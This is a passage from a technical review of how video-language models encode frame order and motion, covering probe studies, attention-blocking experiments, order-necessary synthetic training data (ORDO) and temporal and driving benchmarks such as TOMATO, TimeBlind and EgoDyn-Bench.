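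A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, a·s + b·n + c. Here s is +1 if the water or candle rises in the clip and −1 if it falls, and n is the direction it normally goes, coded the same way. The sums for the two forward clips, the filling glass and the shrinking candle, are a + b + c and −a − b + c. For the reversed clips they are −a + b + c and a − b + c. Both pairs average to c, so no weights can put both forward clips above a threshold and both reversed clips below it. A model could therefore encode that the candle is rising, and that candles normally shrink, while a linear probe failed to tell forward from reversed. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the information may survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

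The information may also have moved to other tokens. As in the camera-movement test, the probed position comes before the words of the prompt, so the tokens for those words could have picked up the direction of the event before layer 18. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that the signal disappears rather than spreading, but they didn't probe the other tokens in these layers.

To show that an expectation overrides the evidence, researchers would need to find the usual event represented in the model's late states for reversed clips, then change those states and see whether the description changes. The paper includes neither test for reversed clips. Its probe results fit its explanation, but they would look much the same if the model had passed the information on to the text.

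### Blocking the routes between frames, question and answer

Researchers can trace where information goes by cutting connections inside the language model. In an attention layer, each position t draws on an earlier position s with the weight

w(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d + M(t, s)) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d + M(t, r)),

where q and k are lists of d numbers computed from the states at those positions, and the sum runs over all positions r. M is normally zero for every position that t may draw on. Setting M(t, s) to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from s to t in that layer.

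Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, used this method on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model that they had trained further on video questions. The model has 32 layers and receives eight frames. They blocked a type of connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time, because information can get around a narrower block. Then they measured the percentage change in the probability of the model's answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%.

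Suppose the options are "wear jacket" and "take off jacket". The tokens of later frames draw on those of earlier frames roughly between layers 6 and 15, so the model can compare the frames. The words of the question and the options draw on the video tokens between layers 6 and 20. Most of the information that matters for the answer collects at the words of the correct option, and the last token draws on them between layers 16 and 25. The probability of the correct answer starts to rise sharply around layer 20. For a question about which way a grey cube moves, the information reaches the question first and then the option.

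Kim and colleagues checked these routes by removing nearly all the others, which left the model with 42% of its connections. Its score on TVBench, a test designed to require an understanding of time, fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%. Removing the same number of connections at random lowered the score to 40.1%.

This suggests a simpler reason for the fall in Sethuraman and colleagues' probe results. Layers 9 and 18 are about one third and two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model. In Kim and colleagues' model, most of the transfer from video to text is over by about the same depth. After that, the visual tokens contribute little, and they may no longer encode the direction of time even when the model answers correctly. The two studies used different models, so confirming this would require running both experiments on the same one.

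Blocking attention between frames in the first 16 layers lowered accuracy by 18.0 points on scene changes, 24.1 points on pairs of opposite actions and 44.8 points on direction of movement. In one example, the model's answer about which way a sphere moved changed from "to the right" to "to the left". But Kim and colleagues tested only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, which include lucky guesses. A model that guessed among four options would start at 100% on those questions, and any change that made it guess again would lower its score to about 25%. The drops therefore probably overstate how much the model had relied on comparing frames.

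They also looked at wrong answers about opposite actions. In some clips, blocking the connections between frames made the wrong answer less likely, so a faulty comparison between frames had contributed to the error. In others, blocking them made the wrong answer even more likely, so the comparison had favoured the right answer, but too weakly to outweigh what the model took from the individual frames. This second group is the closest example in these experiments of appearance outweighing motion.

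Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, found that blocking attention between frames in every layer barely reduced the performance of four other models. Preventing the text from drawing on the video reduced it much more. However, they used three general video tests, and many questions in such tests don't depend on the order of frames. The text can also still draw on each frame separately. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that the text takes in most of the video information it uses in the early layers, roughly the first 60%.

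### Encoders that represent order

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder hardly compares frames, so its language model would have to do most of the comparing. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether other encoders do better. They froze the encoders and gave them 16 frames per clip. They trained probes on about 169,000 short clips of people handling objects, half of them reversed, and tested the probes on 424 clips of irreversible events.

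These probes work differently from the linear ones. A probe multiplies each token's list of numbers, v_i, by a learned weight, a_i, and adds the results:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_N v_N.

A small network then classifies the sum. Each weight depends on the token's content, not its position in the list, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the result. The probe can therefore use information about time only if the encoder has already put it into the tokens.

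| Encoder | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 (image network) | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | 50.7% |
| V-JEPA-L (video network) | 85.0% |
| V-JEPA-H (video network) | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before training with captions | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with captions | 49.5% |
| People | 89.2% |

The high scores are strong evidence that V-JEPA and the early version of InternVideo2 represent frame order themselves. The low scores are weaker evidence that a model doesn't. DINOv2, for example, returns the same set of tokens for a clip and its reversal, so a probe that ignores token order has to score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder can score 50.7% here and 73.1% in Sethuraman and colleagues' test because their probe had information about which frames came first.

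*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gives further evidence of the difference between encoders. It measured the similarity between the features of a clip and those of the same clip reversed, where 1 means no change. On first-person kitchen videos, the similarity was 0.37 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism, a video network whose training included matching videos with text. Training on video is therefore not enough by itself to make an encoder's features change much when a clip is reversed.

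InternVideo2 shows a similar pattern. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden parts of videos, then to match videos with captions. After the second stage, the probe could still distinguish forward from reversed videos in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped to chance by the final layer. A larger version with six billion parameters showed the same drop. One plausible reason is that a caption such as "a person with a door" fits both directions, so matching captions does little to train the network to distinguish them.

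### What the projector passes on

InternVideo2 returns 4,096 tokens for a clip, 256 for each of 16 moments. A projector reduces the number of tokens for the language model. Han and colleagues compared three projector designs. A Q-Former has a fixed set of learned queries, each of which gathers information from all the tokens. The other two designs average neighbouring tokens and pass the results through a small network. One averages over time, and the other only over space, which keeps all 16 moments separate.

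For each design, the researchers kept the encoder frozen, then trained the projector and adapted the language model on questions about whether a video was playing forward or backward. The table shows the accuracy of the complete models.

| Projector | Before captions, 256 tokens | Before captions, 1,024 tokens | After captions, 256 tokens | After captions, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
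| Averages over time | 78.8% | 91.8% | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| Keeps the moments separate | 92.0% | 95.1% | 68.2% | 73.1% |

With the same encoder and the same number of tokens, one projector did no better than guessing and another reached 95.1%. This is good evidence that information about order can get lost on the way to the language model, but it doesn't show that a Q-Former necessarily loses it. Han and colleagues' probe also used a learned query to gather information from all the tokens, and it reached 81.1% on the same encoder. The Q-Former may have needed more training than one pass through the data.

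Han and colleagues also compare the encoder's 81.1% with the score of InternVideo2VL, a finished video-language model that stayed at 50.0% even after training on the task. That comparison exaggerates what the projector loses, because InternVideo2VL uses the encoder after its training with captions, and the probe on that version scored only 49.5%.

The same version shows that a failed probe doesn't prove that information is gone. The probe scored 49.5%, but a language model that received the moments separately reached 73.1%. It could compare them in ways the probe couldn't. Conversely, the probe did well on some early layers of InternVideo2, while language models trained on those layers stayed near chance. So the fall to 51.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't by itself show whether later layers could still use the direction of time.

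### A model that beats people at one question

In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) trained models with a reward for interpreting a clip and its reversal differently. They report gains of more than 20% at best on their own test of temporal order and more than 10% on standard video questions. A model can give different answers for the two versions without answering correctly, so the gains suggest that the models learned to use order for more than telling the versions apart.

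Han and colleagues trained for the forward-or-backward question directly. They combined the early version of InternVideo2, the projector that keeps moments separate, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Training on about a million general examples left it at 50.7%. Adding forward-or-backward questions about some 339,000 clips raised it to 98.1%, compared with 89.2% for people and 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the better of the two closed models in the comparison. (The other was GPT-4o, so the leading models of late 2026 are missing here too.)

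The model was trained on this exact question hundreds of thousands of times, so its lead over people doesn't mean that it understands time better. Its average on TVBench rose only from 41.6% to 42.8%. On TVBench's questions about which way an object moves, its score rose from 21.6% to 28.9%, and guessing would score 25%. A model can therefore detect reversed videos almost perfectly and still do little better than chance at identifying which way an object moves.

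## Training clips that still frames cannot solve

Training on reversed clips made a model excellent at detecting reversal but hardly better at naming the direction of motion. What a model learns about motion therefore seems to depend closely on what its training questions require, and many of those questions can be answered without using motion.

Suppose a training set asks whether a car is moving or parked. Half the cars are moving, 95% of the cars in a lane are moving, and 95% of the cars at the kerb are parked. Training lowers the model's loss, which for each question is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.69. A model that looks only at where the car is, and answers with 95% confidence, has an average loss of

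−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

So appearance alone brings 71% of the possible reduction, and the model never has to compare two frames.

Relying on appearance also weakens the training signal for motion. In a simple model that adds up evidence from both cues, each clip changes the weight on motion in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. At the start, 1 − p is 0.5 for every clip. Once the model has learned to use the car's place in the street, 1 − p is 0.05 for the 95% of clips where appearance gives the right answer and 0.95 for the 5% where it misleads, which averages 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The average update is then less than a fifth of its original size, and half of it comes from the clips where appearance misleads.

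Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MotionEnhancer*, give a general version of this argument. They split the visual feature v at each place in a video into a static part and a part that changes over time:

v = v_stat + v_dyn.

If v_stat is enough to answer most training questions, the gradients for v_dyn are small or rare, and the model ends up with

p(t | v) ≈ p(t | v_stat),

where t is a word of the answer. The conclusion depends on how many questions static cues can answer, which Xu and colleagues don't measure. Lee and colleagues' estimate that less than 1% of one dataset's questions concern the direction of movement makes the premise plausible.

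Xu and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that training teaches the wrong probability. A video-language model learns p(t | V), how likely a word is given the video, but they say questions about motion require p(V | t), where and when the video shows what the word means. Bayes' rule links the two probabilities, and a model that predicted the right words for every video would have to use motion whenever motion was the only difference between two videos. The problem is that the training data rarely contain such pairs.

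### Borrowing attention from a video generator

A video generator has to produce movement, so it can't learn its task from static cues alone. Xu and colleagues therefore used CogVideoX, an open generator, as a guide for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. For each training video, they recorded how strongly the generator's attention linked each word to each place and frame. They kept the half of its attention heads with the most motion-like patterns, and the half of the words whose attention was strongest and changed most over time. During training, the video-language model paid a penalty, L_MSE, for differences between its own attention and the generator's:

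L_total = L_AR + λ L_MSE,

where L_AR is the ordinary loss for predicting the answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 52.8% to 57.0% on MotionBench and from 42.6% to 46.9% on FAVOR-Bench, two tests of detailed motion. But 5,000 of the 25,000 training questions came from MotionBench's own training set. Ordinary training on 133,000 other questions about motion, without the generator, gave 55.7% and 47.1%. Using the generator's attention without selecting heads and words gave 54.8% and 44.8%, so the selection helped. None of these comparisons tests whether static cues caused the weakness. Testing that would require changing only how well still frames predict the training answers.

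Yang and colleagues changed the text instead. They trained networks to match videos with captions, adding wrong captions that kept the objects but changed the verb, so that recognising an egg was no longer enough to pick the right one. One network's accuracy at choosing among ten captions rose from 14.7% to 45.1%. It reached only 28.1% when trained with wrong captions that put the actions in the wrong order, so much of the gain depended on training with the same kind of wrong caption as in the test. Even changing the verb doesn't make motion necessary, because a single frame showing a whisk can reveal the action.

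### The same frames with opposite labels

*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang et al., 2026) sets a stricter condition on the frames themselves. A ball at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9 in four successive frames covers distances of 1, 3 and 5, so it is speeding up. In the reversed clip, the ball is at 9, 4, 1 and 0 and covers distances of 5, 3 and 1, so it is slowing down. Both clips contain the same four frames, so someone who saw them as unordered photographs couldn't tell which clip they came from.

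With only these two clips, a model could learn that balls moving right speed up and balls moving left slow down. To prevent this, Luan and colleagues choose the direction of travel at random, which adds the mirror image of each clip.

| Positions | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 9 | right | speeding up |
| 9, 4, 1, 0 | left | slowing down |
| 9, 8, 5, 0 | left | speeding up |
| 0, 5, 8, 9 | right | slowing down |

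Each pile of frames now occurs once with each label, and so does each direction.

Luan and colleagues call data order-necessary for two labels if every collection of frames is equally likely under both. Let S be the frames of a clip without their order, including any repeats, and let A and B stand for "speeding up" and "slowing down". For every question, the condition is

P(S | A) = P(S | B).

To see why a model can't separate these labels without the order, suppose it receives only S. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ball is speeding up is

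P(A | S) = P(S | A) P(A) / [P(S | A) P(A) + P(S | B) P(B)].

Because P(S | A) and P(S | B) are equal, they cancel, leaving

P(A | S) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)].

S has disappeared from the right-hand side, so the frames don't help the model predict the label. The best it can do is always choose the more common label, which is right half the time if both are equally common. Shuffling the frames doesn't change this, because the random order is chosen without regard to the label and so adds no information to S. A model trained on shuffled frames can memorise individual clips but can't learn a rule that works on new ones.

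The condition is stricter than requiring the right answer to depend on the order of the frames. If every training clip of a ball speeding up lasted four seconds and every clip of one slowing down lasted eight, a model could get every label right by counting frames, even though reordering them would still change how the ball appears to move.

Reversing a clip produces an order-necessary pair whenever it turns one label into the other. This works for left and right, for approaching and receding, and for which of two objects starts moving first. It doesn't work for constant speed, which stays constant in reverse. Luan and colleagues gave the constant-speed clips the same endpoints and path as the others, but a ball at positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 still produces a different set of frames from a ball whose speed changes. A model could identify constant speed by sorting the frames by position and checking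 whether the gaps are equal, so the proof doesn't cover this label. In practice, a simple classifier using order-free statistics about the object's position and size chose the correct speed label for 40% of clips of objects moving along a path, barely above the 37% it would get by always choosing the most common label.

The counting task needed another approximation. In clips of about half a minute, an object moves back and forth one to twelve times, always covering the same stretch at constant speed. Whatever the count, the sampled positions are spread almost evenly along that stretch, so the frames provide little information about the count without their order.

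### What 4,000 clips changed

Luan and colleagues generated 4,000 such clips. About a third are about changes of speed, and the rest are about direction, out-and-back movements, counting, which object starts first, and how many objects move. The clips run at two frames a second, and rotations and oscillations are slow enough that aliasing doesn't make them appear to reverse.

The researchers froze the vision encoder and projector and trained small additions to the language model's weights. They paired every synthetic clip with a question about a real video and trained the model to keep its original answer probabilities on that question. A run with the largest model took less than four hours on two consumer graphics cards.

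The table shows the change in percentage points on four tests. TOMATO has 1,484 questions designed so that a single frame is not enough to answer them, while TVBench, MotionBench and TempCompass cover a wider range of questions about motion and order. The shuffled-frame control had the same training, except that the frames of each synthetic clip were in random order. The frames of its test videos were in normal order.

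| Model | TOMATO | TVBench | MotionBench | TempCompass | Mean | Mean of shuffled-frame control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +21.7 | +5.6 | −2.3 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +13.8 | +4.2 | −1.3 | +3.0 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | +17.3 | +3.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +5.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.4 | +6.9 | −3.1 | +4.7 | +7.0 | +0.6 |

Most of the improvement can't come from the pictures, questions or answer formats, because the controls received the same ones. Training Qwen3.5-9B with random answers lowered its mean by 5.3 points. The evidence is slightly weaker on TOMATO, where the shuffled-frame control also gained 4.3 points on Qwen3.5-9B and 4.4 on Molmo2-8B.

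On TOMATO's questions about speed, the original Qwen3.5-9B chose "accelerating" or "decelerating" only 9% of the time, whereas the control did so 66% of the time and the ORDO model 67%. When the control chose one of the two, it was right 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The ORDO model was right 96% of the time. Training on shuffled clips therefore taught the model to choose these answers more often, but it needed clips in the correct order to learn which of the two was right.

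TOMATO accounts for most of the average gain. Without it, the average gains for the three larger models were 3.0, 2.0 and 1.1 points. Luan and colleagues also chose the kinds of movement in the training clips with all four tests in mind. The tests therefore measure skills close to the trained ones, though on videos that look very different from the synthetic clips.

MotionBench scores fell for every model. On questions about counting repetitions, the three larger models lost 8.7, 7.3 and 4.4 points. The shuffled-frame control of Qwen3.5-9B lost 7.8 points on the same questions, and the loss was still 6.3 points when the counting clips were removed from training, so neither frame order nor the counting clips fully explain the decline. Part of it may come from training on simple synthetic scenes. Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.9 points on MotionBench as a whole when training included the paired real videos,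 and 8.8 points in the same run without them.

Other training data helped less. With 4,000 examples each, Lee and colleagues' direction questions and synthetic clips from an earlier project, SynRL, both raised Qwen3.5-9B's mean by 2.4 points. Training the model to put shuffled segments in order raised it by 3.0. Forward-or-backward questions added only 0.1, but the model never learned that task from so few examples, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain if it did learn the task.

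The SynRL clips contain static cues of the kind that order-necessary data exclude. A simple classifier using pixel statistics that ignore frame order identified the clips' acceleration label 81% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common label. Luan and colleagues tried to correct for this by reducing the training signal from questions that a model trained on shuffled frames could already answer. The gain was 2.2 points, no better than without the correction. They also cite *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), a controlled study of reinforcement learning on synthetic clips, for the finding that much of the gain from such training doesn't depend on the frames.

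The method also works with real footage. Luan and colleagues took 12-second stretches of steady movement from ordinary videos, changed their playback speed and played them forwards or backwards at random. Training on 4,000 of these clips raised Qwen3.5-9B's mean by 2.9 points, while the same training with shuffled frames lowered it by 0.7. The gain may be smaller partly because these clips cover fewer kinds of movement.

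### Whether every static cue has to go

Two variants of the training data test the condition more directly. The order-invariant variant paired the same clips with questions that don't require order, such as how many balls there are. In the leaky variant, static cues gave away many of the answers. For example, the length of a clip revealed whether an object moving along a path was speeding up. Other questions, such as which of two objects started first, still required order. The first three number columns are for Qwen3.5-9B and the last is for Qwen3-VL-8B.

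| Training | Mean change on the four tests | TOMATO | Accuracy on new synthetic clips | Mean change, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-invariant questions | +1.9 | +1.3 | 52.8% | −1.4 |
| Leaky clips | +5.7 | +16.4 | 65.7% | +4.4 |
| ORDO | +7.6 | +21.7 | 81.1% | +4.9 |
| ORDO with shuffled frames | +0.8 | +4.3 | 52.0% | −0.8 |

The first row shows that watching moving objects isn't enough if the questions don't require the model to follow them. Training on the leaky clips still produced three quarters of ORDO's average gain on Qwen3.5-9B and about 90% of it on Qwen3-VL-8B. Training therefore seems to need a good share of questions that depend on order, but not the removal of every static cue.

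The harm from the leaks is clearer on new synthetic clips without them, where the leaky version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 15 points lower than the ORDO version. It had learned some of the shortcuts, as expected from the argument about loss. It probably avoided others because shortcuts worked less well for detecting changes of speed in the rotating and oscillating objects it trained on, and what it learned from those objects carried over.

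### Shuffled and reversed test videos

A trained model might still answer from appearance, so Luan and colleagues reordered the frames in the test videos without training the model further. They scored every version against the answer for the original video.

| Model on TOMATO | Normal order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ORDO | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
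| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 33.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ORDO | 48.6% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

Nearly all of the advantage from training disappears when the frames are out of order. The original models also do worse, by about nine points, so they already used frame order to some extent.

A low score on reversed clips could mean that the model was confused or that it correctly described the reversed movement. For 457 questions, reversing the clip makes another of the options correct, such as "decelerating" instead of "accelerating". The ORDO models chose that option 54.5% and 47.3% of the time, compared with 19.9% and 25.8% for the original models. This is good evidence that the ORDO models' answers follow motion, at least about half the time.

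Both Qwen models merge neighbouring frames in pairs, so Luan and colleagues also shuffled the pairs without splitting them. Scores were only about 1.5 points higher than when they shuffled all the frames individually. The useful information is therefore in the order of the pairs, which the language model has to work out.

### An existing signal and a new one

To see what training changed inside the models, Luan and colleagues used 164 TOMATO clips in which something speeds up or slows down. At several layers, they trained linear probes to tell the two apart from either the visual tokens or the state at the readout position. In what they call a forced choice, they also compared the scores the model gave to "accelerating" and "decelerating". Guessing gives 50%, and each result is uncertain by about seven points either way.

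| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens, before training | 84% | 80% | at most 61% |
| Visual tokens, after training | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Readout position, before training | 60% at the final layer | at most 62% | at most 66% |
| Readout position in late layers, after training | 85% | 80% | 89% |
| Forced choice, after training | 90% | 84% | 90% |

In the Qwen models before training, the probe could read the change of speed from the visual tokens but hardly from the late readout states, where the model produces its answer. Training barely changed the visual tokens but made the information readable in the readout states. In Molmo2-8B, the probe could read little from either place before training, but it found a clear signal in both afterwards. Molmo2-8B's encoder and projector were frozen and the probe scored 53% on their output, so the language model must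 have learned to compute a signal that a linear probe can read.

It is less certain how much the Qwen models had already computed. The probe on the visual tokens received every time step separately and in order, so it could have done some of the comparison between time steps itself, like Lee and colleagues' probe on the encoder's output.

Qwen3.5-9B provides better evidence, because a probe on its readout state, where the frames are no longer separate, scored 83% at layer 4. The probe's accuracy fell to 60% by the final layer, and the model's own forced-choice answers were 52% correct. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the readout state never scored above 62% before training, so the claim that the model had already computed the change of speed depends on the weaker kind of probe.

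The low results for Molmo2-8B don't prove that it lacked information about speed before training, since the information could have been in a form that a linear probe can't read. According to *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL reach similar scores on questions about time in different ways. One depends mainly on the position codes attached to the tokens, and the other on the order in which the tokens arrive.

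### Removing the readable signal

If the trained models base their answers on the signal that the probes found, removing it should make them guess. Luan and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the readout state, and fitted another probe to what was left. For a direction w of length one, removal replaces the state h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

They repeated this until they had one, four or sixteen directions, then removed them at the readout position in every layer from the middle of the language model onwards.

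The forced-choice result changed by at most 1.2 points, or two of the 164 questions. Removing random directions changed it by at most 0.6 points. The models still distinguished speeding up from slowing down in 84% to 91% of clips, so the readable signal has not been shown to play any part in the answer. By contrast, writing the opposite direction of movement into the readout state of Lee and colleagues' trained model sharply lowered its accuracy.

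The effect may be small because the model stores the change of speed in several ways at once, or in a form that removing a few directions doesn't erase. The researchers also estimated the directions from only about 80 clips at a time, which may be too few to find all the relevant ones in a state with thousands of numbers.

### Pairs of nearly identical videos

Luan and colleagues set two tests aside while designing the training. The first, *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), contains pairs of short videos that show the same things but differ in what happens, such as someone shaking a cup and someone holding it still. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers switch between the videos. The main score, instance accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model answers both questions correctly for both videos.

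A model that ignores the video gives the same answer to a question both times, so it gets 50% of the individual answers right and none of the pairs. Random guessing gets 6.25% of the pairs right, or (½)⁴, while people got 98.2%.

| Model | Individual answers | Pairs at one frame a second | Pairs at five frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
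| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 13.6% | not reported |

Li and colleagues take the large gap between the first two columns as a sign that models often answer from shortcuts. But the stricter score would be lower even without shortcuts. If GPT-5 had an independent 77.3% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all four right 36% of the time, less than the 46.3% it scored.

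GPT-5 scored 3.0% on shuffled frames and 4.5% on a single frame, which is better evidence that the test requires order. TimeBlind still doesn't strictly require it. A shaken cup appears in several places and a still one in one place, so unordered frames could reveal the difference, although GPT-5 didn't manage to use them.

Models did worst on questions about how something happens, such as its speed or force. GPT-5 answered 32.4% of these pairs correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 37.3%. Both models did better when given five frames a second instead of one, but ten worked less well than five. More reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 50.0% on a subset of the questions.

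On TimeBlind, ORDO training raised Qwen3.5-9B from 25.0% to 42.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 20.2% to 33.3%, while the shuffled-frame controls changed by −1.7 and +2.3 points. Training on the leaky clips worked nearly as well here too, and the difference from ORDO is within the margin of error. When the test frames were shuffled, the ORDO models fell to 10.5% and 7.0%.

In the other test, Vinoground, a model chooses which of two captions fits a video, and the captions use the same words in a different order. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 76.2% to 83.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 67.6% to 73.2%. With shuffled frames, all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since neither test influenced the design of the training, these gains are the best evidence that what the models learned from moving balls carries over to other videos.

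Larger models have also improved on TOMATO. ByteDance Seed, which develops the Seed models, reports 55.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 60.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 72.5% for an updated Seed2.0 Lite, whose earlier version scored 57.3%. On TVBench, the same three models scored 71.1%, 69.6% and 80.4%. These are a developer's own figures, and like the TimeBlind results, they don't cover the leading models of late 2026. ORDO brought Qwen3.5-9B to about 54% on TOMATO, though under different test settings. The smaller models in Luan and colleagues' tests fell to about 25% on TOMATO when the frames were shuffled, so a model probably could not reach 72.5% without using frame order.

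## Driving models and the movement of their own car

As with the width in pixels earlier, time to contact is the angular size divided by its rate of growth. Say two cars ahead each span 2 degrees of a driver's view. The image of the first is growing by 0.2 degrees a second and that of the second by 1 degree a second. If the closing speeds stay constant, the first car is 10 seconds away and the second is 2 seconds away.

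The two cars look equally urgent in a single frame. If both are 1.8 metres wide, both are about 52 metres away, and the closing speeds are 5.2 and 25.8 metres a second. Suppose both cars are parked and the driver meets them on separate trips, so each closing speed is the driver's own speed, v. If the brakes slow the driver's car by 8 metres a second every second, the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), which is under 2 metres at the lower speed and about 42 metres at the higher. On the faster trip, the driver has about 10 metres, or 0.4 seconds, before braking has to start.

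Time to contact is the same whichever car is moving, so to tell a parked car from an oncoming one, a system also has to know its ego-motion, the movement of the vehicle carrying the camera. The tests in this section cover ego-motion, not time to contact.

### Fourteen questions about three seconds of driving

*EgoDyn-Bench* (Schäfer, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the same 14 questions about 1,000 three-second clips. Half the clips are real drives from the nuScenes dataset. The other half come from the driving simulator CARLA, and the researchers used a video generator to make them look more realistic. The questions include whether the car is turning left, turning right or going straight, whether it is speeding up, how hard it brakes, and whether it is fastest in the first or second half of the clip. The models received ten frames per clip.

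A program derives the right answers from the car's recorded speed, acceleration and rate of turn, so the labels don't depend on anyone's impression of the video. For example, the answer is "accelerating" if the mean acceleration is above 0.25 m/s² and "decelerating" if it is below −0.25 m/s². But the models aren't given the thresholds, and some are unusual. Braking harder than 1.59 m/s² counts as "emergency", because Schäfer and colleagues set the braking levels by how common they are in the data. But their rule for extreme manoeuvres sets the limit for emergency braking at 3.9 m/s². A model that correctly detected braking of 2 m/s² could answer "moderate" and get no credit.

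Multiplying all the thresholds by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 barely changed the ranking of the models. This test doesn't show how many of the models' errors are only about wording, and the results include no human scores for comparison. People may not find such questions easy, since in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) people reached at most 65% with animated scenes and 56% with the frames side by side in a collage.

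The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer. If a car goes straight in 70 of 100 clips, turns left in 15 and turns right in 15, always answering "straight" gives 70% ordinary accuracy but only 33% balanced accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 38.0% |
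| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| RoboTron-Drive (driving model) | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| ImpromptuVLA (driving model) | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, first frame only | 47.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no frames | 42.3% | 33.5% |

Six of the questions have two options, six have three and two have four. If each question counts equally, a model that always gives the same answer to a question should get

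(6 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 2 × ¼) / 14 ≈ 39%.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower than that without any frames, so the researchers may have averaged differently, and the exact score expected from guessing is uncertain. Most of the models, including both driving models, scored close to the guessing level. Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored clearly above it. The comparison does not include the leading models of late 2026.

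Schäfer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to models falling back on one dominant answer. They also checked whether a model's answers about a clip were consistent with each other, using rules such as "a car that goes straight doesn't change its heading by more than 15 degrees". Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97.9% for consistency when given all the frames and 97.4% when given one. A model that always answers "straight" and "no" would also satisfy that rule, so high consistency isn't evidence that a model understands the movement. The scores are also puzzling because the paper's formula caps them at the average share of rules that a model's answers trigger, which was 84.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

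### A program that follows corners

For comparison, Schäfer and colleagues used visual odometry, a standard way of estimating a camera's movement from its pictures. Their program picks up to 800 corner-like points in a frame, finds them again in the next frame, and calculates the camera rotation that best explains how they moved. Fixed rules then turn the measurements into answers. The answer is "left" if the average rotation is to the left and large enough, and "accelerating" if the points move further from frame to frame as the clip goes on.

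The program can't work out speed in metres per second, so the comparison covers only six questions. On these, giving one fixed answer per question would score about 44%.

| System | Balanced accuracy on six questions |
|---|---|
| Visual odometry | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% |
| RAFT (network that measures pixel motion) | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.1% |
| TartanVO (network that estimates camera movement) | 54.4% |
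| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.3% |
| Older pixel-motion algorithm | 47.0% |

Only one classical baseline, visual odometry, outperforms the largest closed models, although Schäfer and colleagues write that the classical baselines do. Gemini 3 Pro matches RAFT and beats the remaining two. The baselines also had an advantage, since the researchers calibrated the baselines' cut-offs but gave the language models no threshold for "steady". However, the two pixel-motion baselines use a poor rule for acceleration. They treat an expanding picture as a sign that the car is speeding up, but the picture also expands when a car drives forwards at constant speed.

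Even so, visual odometry shows that the frames contain information about the car's own movement that most of the models don't use. It scored 63.5% on the real clips and 64.0% on the restyled simulations, so the restyling doesn't seem to have distorted that movement.

### Giving the model the numbers

Schäfer and colleagues then supplied the car's movement as text in three forms. A summary gives eight values, such as maximum speed and strongest braking. A time series gives speed, acceleration, rate of turn and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) at ten moments. Coordinates give only the car's position and heading at those moments. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its last column covers questions that compare parts of the clip.

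| Input | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 38.9% | 39.3% |
| Summary only | 59.6% | 53.1% |
| Frames and summary | 54.7% | 43.4% |
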